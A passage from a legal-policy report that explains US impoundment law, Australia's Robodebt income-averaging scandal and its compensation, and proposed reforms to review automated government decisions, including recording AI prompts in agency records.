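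GAO also decides whether agencies have unlawfully withheld money. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, the president can ask Congress to cancel spending it has approved, and can withhold the money for 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not agree, the agency must make the money available. The act does not allow an agency to delay spending because it dislikes the policy. GAO applied that rule in January 2020, when it found that the White House had unlawfully withheld military aid from Ukraine. In August 2025 it found that the National Institutes of Health had unlawfully withheld research money.

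The executive branch does not accept GAO's rulings as binding. The White House budget office told agencies this in 2019, as the law professor Samuel Bagenstos recounts in *The Crisis of Appropriations Law*. GAO can sue if an agency refuses to release money, but it must first give Congress 25 days' notice. It used this power in 1975 and dropped the case after the government released the funds. Bagenstos doubts that a new lawsuit would succeed, because today's Supreme Court might decide that GAO lacks standing or even that the president can dismiss the comptroller general.

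Grant recipients have tried to enforce the Impoundment Control Act themselves. In August 2025 the president proposed cancelling $5 billion in foreign aid so close to the end of the financial year that the money would expire before Congress had to respond. Organisations that depended on the aid won an injunction under the APA. The Supreme Court suspended it in September, writing that the government had made "a sufficient showing" that the act barred their suit. The government had argued that Congress assigned enforcement to the comptroller general, which implied that private parties could not enforce the act through the APA.

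Justice Elena Kagan answered in dissent that the act expressly preserves the claims of parties to lawsuits over withheld money. Her reading fits the text better, and the majority's reading leaves enforcement to an office that has hardly ever sued. The case did not settle the question, because the Supreme Court's order was preliminary and the appeals court dismissed the government's appeal in February 2026.

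Even if it were well enforced, the Impoundment Control Act would not stop many automated cuts, because it protects the total that Congress wants spent and not the individual recipients. If an agency uses a chatbot to cancel $60 million in grants to charities and leaves the money unspent, GAO may have a case. But even if the chatbot chose badly, the agency has probably not impounded anything if it gives the $60 million to other charities before the deadline.

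### How Robodebt created debts

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated system to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. The system could spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* explains that the system based the debt on the difference between this average and the income the person had reported.

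Deanna Amato, who later challenged her debt in court, had worked full time for half the year and then claimed a student payment, according to Austaxpolicy. With invented figures, a case like hers would work as follows:

1. From July to December, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight, or A$26,000 in total, and claims no benefits.
2. From January to June she studies, correctly reports no income, and receives A$450 a fortnight for 13 fortnights.
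3. The system divides A$26,000 by 26 and assumes she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight.
4. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$400, she appears to have been entitled to only A$150 a fortnight.
5. The government demands the A$300 difference for 13 fortnights, which comes to A$3,900. A 10% penalty raises it to A$4,290.

She owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady incomes, and many people on benefits have casual jobs or work only part of the year.

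Until Robodebt, staff examined the file and could ask employers for information before deciding that a debt existed. The new system made recipients disprove the debt, according to the royal commission's report as reprinted by Self-Employed Australia. This was especially hard because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some people needed payslips more than five years old.

### Why individual wins did not stop it

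People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which had the power to reconsider the decision. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging a person's income did not prove a debt, and other members made similar rulings. The department did not appeal, and it kept averaging other people's incomes. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the royal commission's finding that appeals to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public. By not appealing, the department avoided both publicity and a more authoritative ruling.

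The tribunal held independent hearings and corrected the debts of people who appealed. The fault in the system was that nobody had to apply the results to everyone else. Under *United States v. Mendoza*, an American agency can similarly decline to apply a result to people who were not part of the case.

The Robodebt scheme also survived several inquiries by oversight agencies, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

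Legal aid lawyers then looked for a test case. The government cancelled one woman's debt after she sued, and her case ended without a ruling on averaging. It cancelled Amato's debt too, but it had already taken her tax refund, and her case continued. In November 2019 the government agreed to a court order stating that averaged income alone could not establish a debt, according to a Senate committee report reprinted by barnoldlaw (2022). The government stopped relying on averaging alone that month and announced refunds in 2020.

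### Compensation and reform

A class action showed the scale of the scheme. The government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The plaintiffs claimed unjust enrichment, arguing that the government had no right to keep the money. They also sought damages for negligence, including for distress, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

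The court approved a A$112 million settlement in 2021, on top of the refunds. Almost a third of the class received none of the settlement (Williams, McEwan and Carter, 2021, *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient*).

In August 2022, a new government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to testify. Its 2023 report called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal", and the evidence the commission uncovered led to a larger settlement. On 23 June 2026, a judge approved A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The average is A$3,800 each. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total.

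The claimants should receive their money by the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Parliament passed a law in September to stop the payments from reducing their benefits. Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the company that financed the lawsuit has separately appealed over its own share.

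Americans harmed by a federal agency would probably find it harder to get this kind of compensation. They could seek a refund of money the agency had wrongly taken, but the APA does not allow damages for distress. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some negligence claims, but it excludes claims about many policy choices, and the government would argue that using averages was such a choice.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a single law on automated decisions. Under that law, people would have a clear way to seek review, websites would explain in plain language how each system worked, and outside experts could examine its rules and algorithms. The commission also wanted a body to audit these systems, a stronger ombudsman, and procedures to bring important tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention. These procedures address the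 failure that let the department ignore Carney's rulings.

The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, at least in principle. Parliament has since replaced the tribunal and revived a council that oversees the review system, but Australia still has no general law on automated decisions. The government consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 and has asked the attorney-general to develop a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

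Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 that would require agencies to disclose automated decision-making, let humans override high-risk decisions and give people a fast review. In her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she complains that an algorithm's decisions on older people's care funding were final for most of a year, until the Senate forced a partial fix. The government is unlikely to support her bill because it is working on its own safeguards, according to her *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). If her account of the care algorithm is right, a similar mistake occurred within three years of the largest scandal of this kind.

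### Whether Congress should enforce its own spending laws

Bagenstos argues that Congress, not the courts, should be the main enforcer of spending laws. Judges look for a particular violation, but many spending disputes have no clear line between legal and illegal conduct. For example, if an agency dismisses so many staff that it cannot spend its budget, it is hard to say whether it broke the law when 10% had gone, or 25%, or 50%. These disputes also change quickly and often need a compromise. He adds that federal courts have recently favoured presidential power, so Congress would be unwise to depend on them.

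Congress has stronger tools than it usually acknowledges. It could fund the government for only a couple of months at a time, or withhold money for a program the president likes until agencies spend money on one he doesn't. It could cut a responsible official's salary to $1. It could set payment dates in law so that, for example, $250 million of a $1 billion program became available each quarter without White House approval. Congress recently took a milder step when it withheld a quarter of the defense secretary's travel budget until he supplied overdue reports and unedited video of military strikes.

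Congress has mostly chosen not to use these tools. Bagenstos concedes this and blames both parties, saying that Republicans cooperated with the president while Democrats concentrated on health care costs. He notes that spending laws passed in early 2026 were more specific than before. That should help some challengers, because an agency has less discretion over money that Congress has reserved for a stated purpose. Congress has also temporarily blocked the budget office's rewrite of the grant rules. But some members would prefer to weaken Congress's position, and a House bill introduced in February 2025 would repeal the Impoundment Control Act.

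A deeper objection is that people harmed by automated cuts may have little political influence. Tribes and prisoners brought more than half of the published cases in which Lawrence found that the lump-sum rule obstructed review. According to an official summary published by Australia's foreign affairs department (DFAT), the country's royal commission found that welfare fraud was tiny but that ministers had given the opposite impression. A minister who expects voters to resent welfare recipients has little reason to look for errors in their debts. Even a well-organised group can lose. Older Americans vote in large numbers, but the Senate declined to take up the resolution against Medicare's AI review pilot.

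Robodebt also supports Bagenstos's argument to some extent. The inquiry that uncovered the new evidence required a change of government. By then the scheme had already ended, because one woman's lawsuit had forced the government to concede. The political process seems to work better for investigating a scandal and paying for the harm than for stopping an unlawful cut that affects a small or unpopular group.

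Bagenstos's approach is therefore most convincing for budgets and staffing, where Congress can state how much it wants spent or how many people an agency needs. It is much weaker when software picks the wrong recipients within a lawful budget. He accepts that grant holders need to be able to go to court for urgent relief, and one of his proposals would allow this.

### Four possible changes to American law

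| Change | Gap it would address | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Let district courts hear grant terminations | Grant holders can win money but not reinstatement | The government may pay for grants it could lawfully have ended |
| Allow challenges when an agency adopts a system | People must wait until the system harms them | Lawsuits could delay useful systems |
| Guarantee notice and an appeal | People do not know that software affected their case | Staff time for appeals |
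| Put AI use in the administrative record | Challengers cannot prove what the software did | Record-keeping, and less privacy for officials' deliberations |

**District courts and grants.** Bagenstos proposes that Congress state that the possibility of later damages in the Court of Federal Claims does not prevent a district court from stopping an unlawful grant termination. This would largely remove the problem that the Tucker Act creates for grant holders. A charity whose clinic depends on a grant could ask the court for an order before it lost its staff.

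The government might be unable to recover payments if it eventually won, but the public would have received the clinic's services in the meantime. The change would not help a charity whose grant agreement allowed the termination, unless the agency had broken another law.

Courts presume that a provision in a spending law lasts only for the year the law covers, so a permanent change needs careful wording. In one case, an appeals court held that even the word "hereafter" did not make a provision permanent. Amending the APA or the Tucker Act would be safer.

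**Challenging a system when an agency adopts it.** Congress could declare that adopting a screening system is a final agency action. This would meet one requirement for judicial review, but challengers would still need standing, a constitutional requirement that Congress cannot remove. If a system will check a million people and wrongly cut off 3,000, each person faces a 0.3% risk, which a court would probably find too small. An association with many members might not do better, because the Supreme Court held in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009) that a group cannot rely on the statistical likelihood that some unidentified member will be harmed.

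Early challenges would therefore help mainly people an agency had already warned of a cut. For everyone else, an independent audit before launch would be more useful. Congress could ask GAO to do the audit but probably could not let GAO halt the system, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. Congress could perhaps give that power to an inspector general, but the president could dismiss an inspector general who used it.

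The Transparent Automated Governance Act, a 2023 Senate bill, would have directed the Office of Management and Budget to issue guidance requiring agencies to notify people when they used certain automated systems in important decisions, and to offer human review of adverse results. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. A statutory right to notice and review would be stronger than guidance because a court could enforce it directly.

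Notice would make hidden systems easier to challenge, but correcting a common error through appeals takes a lot of time. In the same example, suppose better notices led 30% of the people affected by wrongful cuts to appeal, up from 5%. The appeals would take 9,000 hours, nearly as long as reviewing every file, but would correct only about a quarter as many errors.

Congress could instead require an agency that loses an appeal because of a fault to reopen every case the fault affected or promptly appeal the ruling. Under such a rule, Carney's rulings might have ended Robodebt in 2017. One mistaken ruling could create thousands of hours of work, so the agency would need a quick way to contest it.

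**AI use in the record.** Congress could amend the APA to require that the record include the prompt, the output, the software version and a note of what the official changed. Saving this material costs little. With such a record, the humanities grant holders would have learned what DOGE had done as soon as they sued, without a fight over discovery.

The rule could cover only material used to select or justify a cut, so that officials can still explore ideas privately. It would also need a duty to save that material and a consequence for not saving it, such as setting the decision aside unless the agency can show that the AI made no difference. Otherwise an official could avoid the rule by using a chatbot on a personal phone.

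A change to the APA would not apply to layoff appeals at the Office of Personnel Management, which would need their own disclosure rule.
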